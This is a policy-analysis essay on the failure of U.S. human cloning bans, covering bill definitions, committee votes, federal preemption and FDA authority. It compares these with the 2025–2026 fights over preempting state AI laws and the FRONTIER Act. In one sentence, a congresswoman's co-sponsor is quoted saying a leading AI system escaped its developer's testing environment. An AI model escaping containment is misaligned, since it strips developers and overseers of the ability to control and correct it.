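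Canada's definition, read literally, makes the treatment a crime. A fertilised egg counts as an embryo in Canadian law, and the treatment creates a new embryo whose chromosomes all come from that one. Doctors could avoid the definition by moving the nucleus before fertilisation, since the chromosomes would then come from two people. But another part of the act forbids genetic changes that descendants can inherit, and it probably covers both versions of the treatment.

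Splitting an embryo means dividing it when it has only a few cells, so that each part develops into an identical embryo. A clinic could implant one, freeze the other and implant it years later, giving the parents a younger copy of their child. None of the four American bills would have stopped this. Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican, told the Judiciary Committee that Congress had to address both embryo splitting and nuclear replacement when used for reproductive cloning, but the bill he was supporting dealt only with nuclear replacement. The Canadian guide lists embryo splitting among the techniques the law forbids.

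Nobody has yet cloned a human being without using an egg. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, predicted in the same committee meeting that within 50 or 60 years scientists would be able to grow a person from any cell in the body without transferring it into an egg. All four American definitions require an egg, so none of them would have banned this method. According to Canada's guide, the country's ban will apply to any new cloning technique.

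The New Atlantis found that American proposals almost always define cloning by specific procedures, while other countries often use broader, conceptual definitions. Canada's approach closes more gaps, but *Is research in Canada limited to "surplus" embryos?* reports that some critics said the country's prohibitions held back stem cell research and misused the criminal law. In *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, Bubela, Kleiderman and colleagues (2019) argued that Canada's regulation of this research was disproportionate and that a parliamentary review was long overdue.

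### The industry's objection in 1998

S. 1601, the total ban that Christopher Bond and Bill Frist took to the Senate floor in February 1998, defined the forbidden act too broadly. An opponent complained in the debate that the bill had "no definitions of critical terms" (Congressional Record, 1998). The Biotechnology Industry Organization (1998) had described the problems in a memo three days earlier.

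S. 1601 would have made it a crime to produce an embryo by SCNT, whether or not the embryo was a copy of anyone. It therefore covered the transfer of a nucleus that came from ordinary fertilisation, which the memo called "the opposite of cloning". It also covered the transfer of a nucleus whose DNA scientists had altered, and the use of nuclear transfer to treat mitochondrial disease. The group's remaining complaint was that the bill would stop scientists from making stem cells matched to a patient, even if they did not intend to produce a child.

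Bond and Frist had included a section protecting all research that the bill did not "specifically" prohibit. The memo called this circular, because it protected only research that the bill already allowed. The group wanted a broad exemption for biomedical research on stem cells instead.

Weldon's 2001 bill dealt with several of these points. By requiring asexual reproduction and a near-identical copy, it excluded embryos that began with ordinary fertilisation. But a scientist who altered enough of the DNA could argue that the embryo was no longer "virtually identical" to anyone. In his 2013 total ban, Andy Harris replaced that requirement with "a human or predominantly human genetic constitution", which brought altered nuclei back into the ban, as in 1998.

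Weldon's bill was better worded, but it still prohibited research cloning and still had the circular clause on research, and the industry endorsed the narrow ban in 2001. The version introduced in April 2001 prohibited trade in cloned embryos. The July version added "any product derived from such embryo", without defining "derived". Democrats on the Judiciary Committee warned that this might make it a crime to import a synthetic drug modelled on a protein from a cloned embryo.

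### Whether a ban on implantation can be enforced

The committee's Republican majority gave a practical reason for banning the embryo and not just the pregnancy. Its argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can clone a child without first making a cloned embryo.
2. If research cloning is legal, laboratories could build up stocks of cloned embryos, which people could buy and sell without anyone knowing.
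3. Implanting an embryo is "a relatively easy procedure" and takes place out of sight.
4. The government therefore could not police a ban on implantation, and the only effective ban is on making the embryos.

The Bush administration also thought a total ban would be easier to enforce. In *Testimony before house government reform committee on human cloning*, Bryant (2002) said for the Justice Department that a general ban did not seem to pose "insuperable challenges", because it would define exactly which act was illegal. He called these observations tentative.

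Ten Democrats on the committee replied in a written dissent that the majority had not explained how anyone would enforce the total ban either. SCNT takes place in a dish in a private laboratory, and the embryos look the same as those from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The witness Panos Zavos had testified that every advanced IVF laboratory had the technology, and there were 55 such laboratories in New York City alone. The Democrats argued that anyone willing to break the law to clone a child would also break it to make an embryo. They thought a pregnancy and birth were more likely to attract police attention than an experiment.

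They were probably too confident that a cloned birth would be easy to prove. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid announced that an American woman had given birth overseas to a clone of herself. It promised genetic tests, but Judith Johnson of the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2003 that it had released no results. A cloned baby looks like any other, and the police would need DNA from both the child and the person copied to prove a crime.

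The dissent argues persuasively that neither ban would let the police see what happens inside a laboratory, but it does not fully answer the majority's point about supply. Under a narrow ban, a person who wanted a cloned child could try to buy an embryo from a legal laboratory, or hire staff who had learned the technique there. Under a total ban, that person would have to find or train people to do it in secret. The Democrats replied that he or she could go to Britain, where research cloning was legal. This is true, but going to Britain would still be more trouble than finding an embryo or trained staff at home.

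A law could also have limited the supply of cloned embryos by requiring laboratories to account for each one and admit inspectors. Greenwood's bill required scientists to register but not to keep such records, and no member offered a committee amendment to require them. If either side had been mainly concerned with enforcement, record-keeping and inspections would have been an obvious compromise to suggest.

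### The contest over names

David Prentice, who advised senators opposed to cloning, told the Los Angeles Times: "If you can control the terminology, then you control the debate." Supporters of research cloning called it "nuclear transplantation", which described the technique and mentioned neither a clone nor an embryo. They also called it "therapeutic cloning", after its purpose, although no therapy yet existed. Opponents used terms that described the result, "clone and kill" and "human embryo farms".

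Some of these terms appear in official documents. When senators introduced a narrow ban in May 2002, a sponsor asked the Senate to protect "nuclear transplantation to create stem cells", according to the Congressional Record. The White House used "human embryo farms" in its 2007 statement against DeGette's bill.

The most valuable term was "human cloning", because everyone opposed the practice. Sam Brownback's total ban, the U.S. Senate's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2002), had almost the same title as the rival narrow ban, the U.S. Senate's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2002* (2002). In the House, Weldon and DeGette used the title too. Weldon defined human cloning as complete once an embryo existed. DeGette defined it as beginning only when someone implanted the embryo, so making cloned embryos in a laboratory did not count. Each sponsor could therefore claim to ban all human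 cloning.

Weldon told the House in 2007 that DeGette's bill should be called the "Human Clone Implantation Prohibition Act". That title would have been more accurate, but few members would have worried about voting against a bill with that name. Christopher Smith called the bill a "phony ban". DeGette accurately described it as a ban on reproductive cloning, "nothing more, nothing less", though her definition did not include the word "reproductive".

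### A drafting problem or a moral one

In April 1998, Kaeser wrote in *Nationwide Human Cloning Ban Stymied as Impact Beyond Stated Goal Is Debated* that the differences between the two Senate bills "may be irreconcilable", and attributed them to a disagreement over the status of the earliest embryos. On this view, no wording would have satisfied both sides.

If drafting was the main obstacle, members should have accepted clarifications that left the scope of the ban alone, clearer bills should have won over opponents, and legislatures elsewhere should also have had trouble writing a ban. If the obstacle was moral, the important votes should have been about embryos, and legislatures where one side had a clear majority should have passed a law.

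The Judiciary Committee's markup of Weldon's bill in July 2001 provides some of this evidence. Members voted on six amendments and rejected them all.

| Sponsor | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Schiff | Ban cloning only when the intent is to start a pregnancy, with a five-year sunset clause | Lost 11–19 |
| Zoe Lofgren and John Conyers | Protect research and therapies using stem cells from human embryos | Lost 11–18 |
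| Sheila Jackson Lee | Protect IVF and other help with "any form of sexual reproduction" | Lost 10–17 |
| Robert Scott | End the ban after five years | Lost on a voice vote |
| Robert Scott | Allow imports of medical products that cannot develop into a person | Lost on a voice vote |
| Robert Scott | Exempt a woman who receives a cloned embryo in order to become pregnant | Lost on a voice vote |

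Schiff's amendment would have turned the total ban into a narrow one, so either explanation would predict its defeat. He said he would not argue about when life begins, because nobody on the committee had ever persuaded anyone else about it.

Jackson Lee's amendment is the best test, because it would have left the ban on cloning embryos in place. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who managed the bill, opposed the amendment as unnecessary and said "any form" was too broad. Barr agreed that the bill did not affect infertility treatment, but suspected people who proposed unnecessary amendments of trying "to come in through the back door". Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already said of the Lofgren amendment that members call a clarification unnecessary when they find it inconvenient.

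The Democrats then warned in their dissent that the bill might outlaw a treatment in which doctors add cytoplasm, the fluid inside a cell, from a healthy egg to an infertile woman's egg. This reading was weak because Weldon's definition applied only to eggs without a working nucleus, and the treatment leaves the nucleus in place. One sentence in the bill could have settled the matter, and the majority's refusal to add it suggests that neither side trusted the other's wording.

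The Lofgren amendment would have changed the bill's scope, although it looked like a clarification. Smith said that the bill already allowed stem cell research and that the amendment did not say how scientists could obtain the embryos. Frank offered to support tighter language, but Lofgren had made clear that she wanted to protect research on stem cells taken from cloned embryos, which the majority wanted to prohibit.

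Smith opposed the import exemption, arguing that sales to Americans would encourage foreign companies to make more cloned embryos, one of which might eventually become a child. Opposing the exemption is a roundabout way to prevent a birth, and the argument makes more sense as an objection to making the embryos at all.

Scott's amendment to exempt women exposed a defect in the bill. He feared that a woman who became pregnant with a cloned embryo would be a criminal because the bill made it a crime to receive one. Smith did not deny this, and said the exemption would protect women who knowingly took part in an unethical experiment. Six years later, when DeGette made the same point, Weldon said that the crime was creating the embryo and that his bill did not apply to the woman. The bill's supporters had thus given different answers on whether a mother could go to prison under it.

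The difficulty of the subject mattered to at least one member, Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, who said he had nearly co-sponsored the bill before deciding that he didn't know enough. He wished the full committee had held hearings, and he voted no. But only one of the five sections of the Democrats' dissent was about infertility treatment. Most of the rest was about research, which no clarification could have protected without changing the bill's purpose.

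State laws are better evidence that drafting was not the main obstacle. The New Atlantis counted 17 states with bans on human cloning, seven covering all cloning and ten covering only reproductive cloning. Some of these laws passed despite being unclear. A 1973 Minnesota statute, for example, appears to forbid research that destroys cloned embryos, but the state's scientists don't read it that way.

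## Whether federal law overrides state law

Seventeen states had banned some form of human cloning by 2015, but Congress had banned none. When states act first, anyone who drafts a federal ban has to decide whether it will leave stricter state laws in place (a federal floor) or override them (a federal ceiling). This choice can change who supports a bill even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

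### The bargain

The argument that preemption changes who supports a bill has five premises.

1. Companies that sell nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and would like those rules to be lenient.
2. While Congress passes nothing, states can write their own rules, and some will write strict ones.
3. Companies that expect strict state rules will therefore accept a moderate federal rule if it is also a ceiling. As a floor, the same rule is worth little to them, because strict states can add to it.
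4. A ceiling takes laws away from the states that passed them and from the advocates who fought for them. They will oppose the bill unless the federal rule is at least as good as what they expect from the states.
5. A disputed bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, usually including some senators who are close to the industry and some who are close to the advocates. A ceiling can win the industry's friends and lose the advocates', and a floor can do the reverse.

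Suppose one state has a rule with a strictness of 6 out of 10, another state has no rule, and Congress is considering a rule with a strictness of 3.

| Federal law | Strict state | State with no rule | What a company must meet to sell in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Floor at 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Ceiling at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A company that sells one product in both states already has to meet the strict state's rule, so a federal floor would not change its burden, but a federal ceiling would halve it. A laboratory that works only in the state with no rule has no reason to want either, since both would raise its burden from 0 to 3.

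Preemption matters more for AI than it did for cloning because an AI company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a single large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. A scientist who wanted to clone embryos could work in a state that allowed it. The federal ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics, which passed in 2015 with the industry's support and replaced differing state bans, is closer to the AI case.

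The third and fourth premises depend on what each side expects state laws to be. If the industry expects harsh state laws and the advocates expect weak ones, both can gain from the same federal ceiling. If both expect harsh laws, the advocates will want a much stronger federal rule before they agree to give up state regulation.

### The clause in the Greenwood bills

James Greenwood introduced his narrow ban on cloning on 14 June 2001 and again, with Florida Democrat Peter Deutsch, on 24 July. Both texts, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, contain the same preemption clause. It would have voided any state or local rule on somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT) that was "different than, or in addition to" the federal rules, and any state law that "prohibits or restricts research" on SCNT in humans. It would have exempted state laws "in effect as of the day before" Congress passed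 the act.

The clause would have voided state bans on research cloning except those already in place. Michigan would have kept its 1998 ban on all human cloning, but Arkansas and North Dakota would have lost the total bans they passed in 2003, and South Dakota would have lost the one it passed in 2004. The exception would have softened opposition from states that already had bans, but it would also have given other legislatures a reason to pass one before the federal bill became law.

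The bill's ten-year sunset probably did not cover its rule against new state bans on research cloning. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the new section would stop applying after ten years to "any activity described in subsection (a)", which meant using cloning to start a pregnancy and did not include research cloning. If the text is read literally, the federal ban on cloning a child would have expired in 2011, while the rule against new state bans would have continued indefinitely. A court might have read the text differently, but a member who wanted states to be free to ban research cloning had good reason to object.

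Dave Weldon's total ban did not need a preemption clause, because people could face federal prosecution for research cloning even in states that permitted it. A narrow ban does not cover research cloning, so without preemption any state could still prohibit it. Supporters of the research therefore had more to gain from a preemption clause than their opponents did.

The New Atlantis listed the state laws in its 2015 survey, and legislatures may have changed some of them since.

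| Type of law | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all human cloning | 7 | Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Virginia |
| Ban on reproductive cloning only | 10 | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey, Rhode Island |
| Neither | 33 | The rest, including Oregon, the site of the 2013 experiments |

Some states also set cloning policy through funding. Arizona, Indiana, Louisiana, Michigan and Nebraska barred public funding for any cloning research, and since 2007 Missouri's legislature had regularly limited funding for human cloning in its spending bills. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research, including research cloning. Weldon's bill had no preemption clause, but its total ban would have criminalized work that California was funding, so it would also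 have overridden some states' choices.

### Whether preemption cost votes on cloning

In July 2001 the House Judiciary Committee rejected Adam Schiff's substitute for Weldon's bill by 11 to 19. Besides narrowing the ban and ending it after five years, the substitute would have overridden any state ban on cloning techniques that was not already in force. Because the committee voted on all three changes together, the vote doesn't show which of them the 19 members objected to.

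In the next roll call, the committee rejected the Lofgren amendment on stem cell research, which would not have preempted state law, by 11 to 18. According to the House Judiciary Committee report, the same 11 members voted for both this amendment and Schiff's substitute, and all 18 who opposed it had also opposed Schiff's. The only difference was Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, who voted against Schiff's substitute and did not vote on Lofgren's amendment. This is slight evidence that neither preemption nor the sunset clause changed how members voted.

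On the House floor a week later, Greenwood's own bill lost by 178 to 249, 36 votes short of passing. Preemption was decisive only if 36 members would have supported a narrow ban but rejected this one because it overrode state law. The opponents' main stated objection was to research cloning, and that dispute over scope is enough to explain the result. Preemption may have lost Greenwood a few votes, but nobody can show that it did, because none of the 2001 votes tested it by itself.

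### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge ordinance

Congress had faced the question of local rules twenty years before Dolly, over recombinant DNA research, a new field in which scientists joined genes from different organisms and put them into bacteria or other cells. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines, which bound only laboratories that took federal money. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, called for a pause in the experiments thought most dangerous while a board of residents studied them. The board concluded that the work could go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council wrote these conditions into law in February 1977.

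Members of Congress then introduced bills to extend the guidelines to private laboratories, but they disagreed about how much freedom cities like Cambridge should have to set their own rules. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted a national commission to regulate the research, with states and cities free to set stricter rules. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, proposed to restrict local rules much more. Scientific societies and universities lobbied for a single national standard and against Kennedy's bill. Kennedy abandoned his bill in the autumn of 1977, a revised House bill did not reach the floor in 1978, and Congress never passed such a law.

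The scientists behaved much as the third premise predicts. They would accept federal regulation if it barred states from setting stricter rules, and they fought it if it did not. Preemption was only one reason the bills failed. By 1978 many biologists thought the research was safer than they had first feared, and the National Institutes of Health was preparing to relax its guidelines. As with cloning, a law came to seem less urgent while its sponsors were still arguing over its terms.

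### State AI laws in Congress in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster, so the provision did not need 60 votes in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* recounts.

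The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose, much as Trent Lott voted against cloture on his own cloning amendment in 2001. The moratorium's terms help explain why it lost. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, it would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The industry would have gained protection from state laws without accepting any federal rule in return, so senators who cared about children's safety or consumer protection had no reason to vote for it.

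That autumn, technology companies tried to get a similar provision into the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, supported them. In a letter of 26 November, released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), members of Congress told the leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed including a moratorium in the bill. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it and that Republicans were looking for another place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

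On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't void a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid regulation under one, or a court ruling.

States kept legislating. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most capable models. By June 2026 states were "increasingly" doing what Trump had warned them not to do, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). But after governors vetoed or otherwise stopped broader bills, including some on bias in AI systems, legislators proposed narrower ones on chatbots for children, AI in the workplace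 and catastrophic risks.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation. It called for broad preemption of state AI laws and "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). The framework came closer than the moratorium had to trading preemption for federal regulation, but it offered little to supporters of stricter rules.

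On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It came shortly after Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted substantial federal duties for AI companies, and Trahan, who had wanted stronger oversight, accepted broad preemption of state law.

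The draft would have required the largest developers to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and pay licensed private organisations to check their work. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which had been getting $15 million.

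In return, states could not have passed or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", in the words of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Greenwood's cloning bill spared existing state laws, but this draft did not. Trahan's office sorted the state laws into three groups:

- The draft would have turned the main frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315) into national standards.
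- It would have voided California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content.
- It would have kept state laws on how people use AI products, along with general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and product liability.

The ban on state laws would have ended after three years. Trahan's office argued that this would force Congress to stay engaged. The audit requirements would have ended then too, unless Congress renewed them. These deadlines would have given each side a reason to negotiate again, but any renewal would have had to pass every veto point a second time.

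The House Democratic Commission on AI, which was preparing the party's policies, opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation of their own. Some Democrats also had a reason to wait because they hoped to win the House in November and write a bill without Obernolte. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

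More surprisingly, industry groups also objected, as did labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The industry groups' objections show that a federal ceiling on state rules does not win the support of a whole industry. Small companies that would have escaped California's rule on training data stood to gain from the draft, while the largest developers would have had to pay for the audits.

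### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft on frontier AI and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, with the same four co-sponsors, two from each party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the bill would replace "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill that could pass.

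The new preemption clause, section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is narrower. It covers only what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, how outsiders audit developers, and how developers report safety incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems. But section 9 has no sunset clause, so the limits on states would be permanent unless Congress repealed them.

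The table compares the four attempts to limit state laws.

| Proposal | What states could not regulate | Existing state laws | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood, 2001 | SCNT, including research | Kept | Probably unlimited for research |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most matters specific to AI | Suspended | Ten years |
| Draft, June 2026 | Development of AI models | Voided | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Probably voided | Unlimited |

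It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would override existing state laws, because section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. "New" could mean obligations that a state creates after the act passes, in which case California's SB 53 would survive. It could also mean any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which suggests that the sponsors intend something broader still. A court would start with the words of the act, so the sponsors would have done better to name the three laws in it.

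The bill might also leave California unable to enforce its own safety plan requirement for about a year before the federal one begins. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for safety plans, and developers would have at least a year from enactment before they had to publish their plans, but Section 9 does not delay preemption until then. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, praised the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws alone until the federal replacements are ready.

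State attorneys general could still sue developers, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and could choose to receive companies' safety reports. Trahan's office said in June that the same arrangement meant the federal government was not a "single point of failure". That is only partly true. If the federal attorney general sued first, states could not sue the same developer over the same violations while that case was open. If a state sued first and the federal government followed, the court would have to pause the state's case. An administration that wanted to go easy on a company could therefore hold off state suits by filing its own case and pursuing it slowly.

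### Evidence that narrower preemption won support

The change from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act is better evidence about preemption than anything in the cloning record, because several groups judged both versions. Public Knowledge, which lobbies for consumers on technology policy, opposed the draft and later endorsed the bill. In *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Nat Purser of AVERI said she had worried about the draft and named "the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" as reasons for confidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought it would be difficult to pass.

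Preemption can't explain all of the bill's support, because the sponsors made other changes too. They strengthened the rules on auditing and reporting, and they let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Events may also have helped. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said that a leading AI system had escaped from its developer's testing environment that same week. Trahan's office also naturally quoted people who liked the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

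The bill has not yet come to a vote. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. So far, the preemption clause has affected endorsements, but nobody knows how many members' votes it would change.

### The November revision and the next Congress

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan proposed a revision that keeps stricter state laws, so the federal rules would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum. The revision removes the main objection of the bill's Democratic critics, but it also removes what Obernolte and many Republicans had wanted from the deal.

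The FRONTIER Act is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when the bill will expire. Democrats will then choose which bills get a vote in both chambers, but they will be four votes short of cloture in the Senate. A federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws, would also conflict with the broad preemption the White House requested in March. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House.

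The June ceiling failed to satisfy Democrats, and the November floor will have trouble with Republicans. A deal would probably have to combine a limited ceiling with something Democrats want, such as stronger audits or a firm end date. The industry has less reason to hurry than it did in 2025 if it thinks Trump will veto anything strict, but more reason if large states keep passing laws.

### A weak federal rule that voids strong state laws

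Suppose someone wants Congress to ban the development of superintelligence, but the only bill that can pass is a federal disclosure rule that voids stricter state laws. Whether they should support the bill depends mostly on what the states would do without it.

Some made-up numbers show how. Suppose this person values today's state laws at 2 points, the federal rule at 3, and a strong state law at 10. If the probability that a state passes such a law in the next few years is *p*, refusing the federal bill is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 3 when *p* is above one in eight. A strong state law may be worth less than 10, though, because a state can ban development only within its own borders and a company could train its models elsewhere. If such a law is worth 5, refusing makes sense only when *p* is above one in three.

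For now, *p* appears to be low. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed and that the ones that became law are modest and close to what companies already do. In 2026 a ban supporter would be giving up mostly disclosure laws, which the FRONTIER Act would replace with similar or stronger duties, so on these grounds the trade looks acceptable.

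How far a federal law would restrict later state laws depends on its wording. The June draft would have voided a state ban on developing superintelligence, because such a ban is a law on the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, since a flat ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A court might still strike the ban down for conflicting with the federal scheme. But the act would void a state licensing law, because section 9 covers any requirement to get "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.

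Preemption would also weaken ban supporters' position in Congress. Companies negotiate over federal rules partly because they fear state ones. Under a permanent ceiling, they can oppose any further federal law and lose nothing if they succeed. A temporary ceiling keeps some pressure on companies because they will want it renewed. For supporters of a ban, the FRONTIER Act is therefore better than the June draft in what it lets states regulate, but worse because its ceiling lasts longer.

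The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass the June draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. A ban supporter could reasonably agree and ask that the July text be changed so that preemption begins only when the federal rules are in force, ends on a fixed date, and expressly allows states to ban or license the most dangerous models. The industry would probably accept the first change most easily, because it would only delay permanent preemption by a year or so. The last would hurt the industry most, since it would let states pass the laws that companies fear most.

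## Partial measures that take the place of a ban

A partial measure is a funding rule, agency claim of authority, patent bar or professional norm that forbids part of a practice when no statute bans all of it. Human cloning is subject to at least one of each. Some of the senators who stopped the total ban in 1998 cited these measures as a reason to wait, so the measures may help explain why Congress passed no ban.

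### Limits on federal money

In December 1994 President Clinton barred federal funding for making embryos for research. Congress went further the next year with the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a rider it has renewed in its health spending laws ever since. It forbids spending federal money on "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes" or on research that destroys embryos. The New Atlantis reports that the rider mentioned cloning from the start, and that Congress reworded it in 1997 to cover more precisely the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep.

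After Dolly was cloned, Clinton concluded that these limits did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation and did not bind every federal agency, according to Price (1998), in *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* On 4 March 1997 he sent all departments and agencies a memorandum barring federal money for cloning human beings, as Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998) records. He also asked privately funded scientists to hold off voluntarily. The next year Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that there was "a scientific moratorium on human cloning", but scientists who broke it risked little more than damage to their reputations.

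Neither the rider nor the memorandum affects private or state money, and the Center for Genetics and Society calls Clinton's order "largely symbolic" for that reason. Dickey-Wicker also allows a scientist to make stem cells from an embryo with private money and then seek federal money to study the cells, because the embryo has already been destroyed. The National Institutes of Health refuses to fund research on stem cells from cloned embryos, but this is an administrative policy, and The New Atlantis found no law that would stop a president from changing it.

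### The FDA's claim of authority

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims that nobody may try to clone a child without the agency's permission, whoever is paying. Its acting commissioner, Michael Friedman, first said so on a Washington radio programme on 12 January 1998, days after Richard Seed announced his plans. Javitt and Hudson, in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons* (2003), call the way the agency announced its policy "astonishingly informal".

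The day after the broadcast, Carl Feldbaum of the Biotechnology Industry Organization wrote to the health secretary, Donna Shalala, arguing that the FDA already had the power to stop Seed. Price describes the agency as agreeing with Feldbaum a few days later. But Friedman had made the claim before Feldbaum did, so the industry encouraged it and did not invent it.

In its *Letter about Human Cloning* (26 October 1998), the FDA wrote to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. It told them that anyone who wanted to clone a human being had to file an investigational new drug application, which companies file before they test a new drug on people. The FDA would not let any such study proceed until the applicant had dealt with "major unresolved safety questions". The agency repeated this to researchers in March 2001, and it still claimed the authority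 in 2026 on its web page *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*.

No court has ruled on the claim. The House Judiciary Committee set out the agency's two legal theories in 2001:

- Biological product: the FDA can regulate biological products that treat medical conditions. On this theory, a cloned embryo is such a product and infertility is the condition.
- Drug: the law's definition of a drug includes articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A cloned embryo does this to a woman by making her pregnant.

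Price thinks the drug theory is too broad. If an embryo is a drug because it causes pregnancy, then every embryo is a drug, and the FDA could demand an application for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or even for sex. The agency had never claimed that power over IVF, and when Congress regulated fertility clinics in 1992, it gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control. The theory also depends on an embryo's effect on a woman's body, so it would not cover an artificial womb.

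The infertility theory avoids some of these problems, because infertility is a medical condition and pregnancy is not a disease. But it might not cover a fertile couple who wanted to clone a child who had died.

Javitt and Hudson suggest a better theory for the FDA's authority over cloning. Cloning resembles gene therapy, which the FDA already regulates, because both put genetic material into cells. The difficulty is that in cloning the patient doesn't exist yet. They argue that Congress implicitly gave the FDA power to protect future people in 1962, when it strengthened the drug laws after thalidomide had caused birth defects. But they also describe the agency as "floundering for a regulatory hook". Richard Merrill, the FDA's former chief counsel, said in 2003 that the agency had not yet made its best case.

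The FDA's claim of authority over cloning would have other limits even with a better legal theory behind it. The agency can consider only whether a product is safe and effective, and on 10 February 1998 it told Senator Edward Kennedy that its authority did not address "the larger question" of whether to prohibit cloning altogether. The claim also does not cover research cloning in which nobody intends a pregnancy.

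The penalties were uneven too. According to Price, breaking the rules on biological products was a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $500, though other provisions allowed felony charges or much larger civil penalties. The total ban before the Senate in 1998 set a maximum of ten years in prison. Since 2024, judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that year the Supreme Court also struck down the federal rule against bump stocks.

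### The bar on patents

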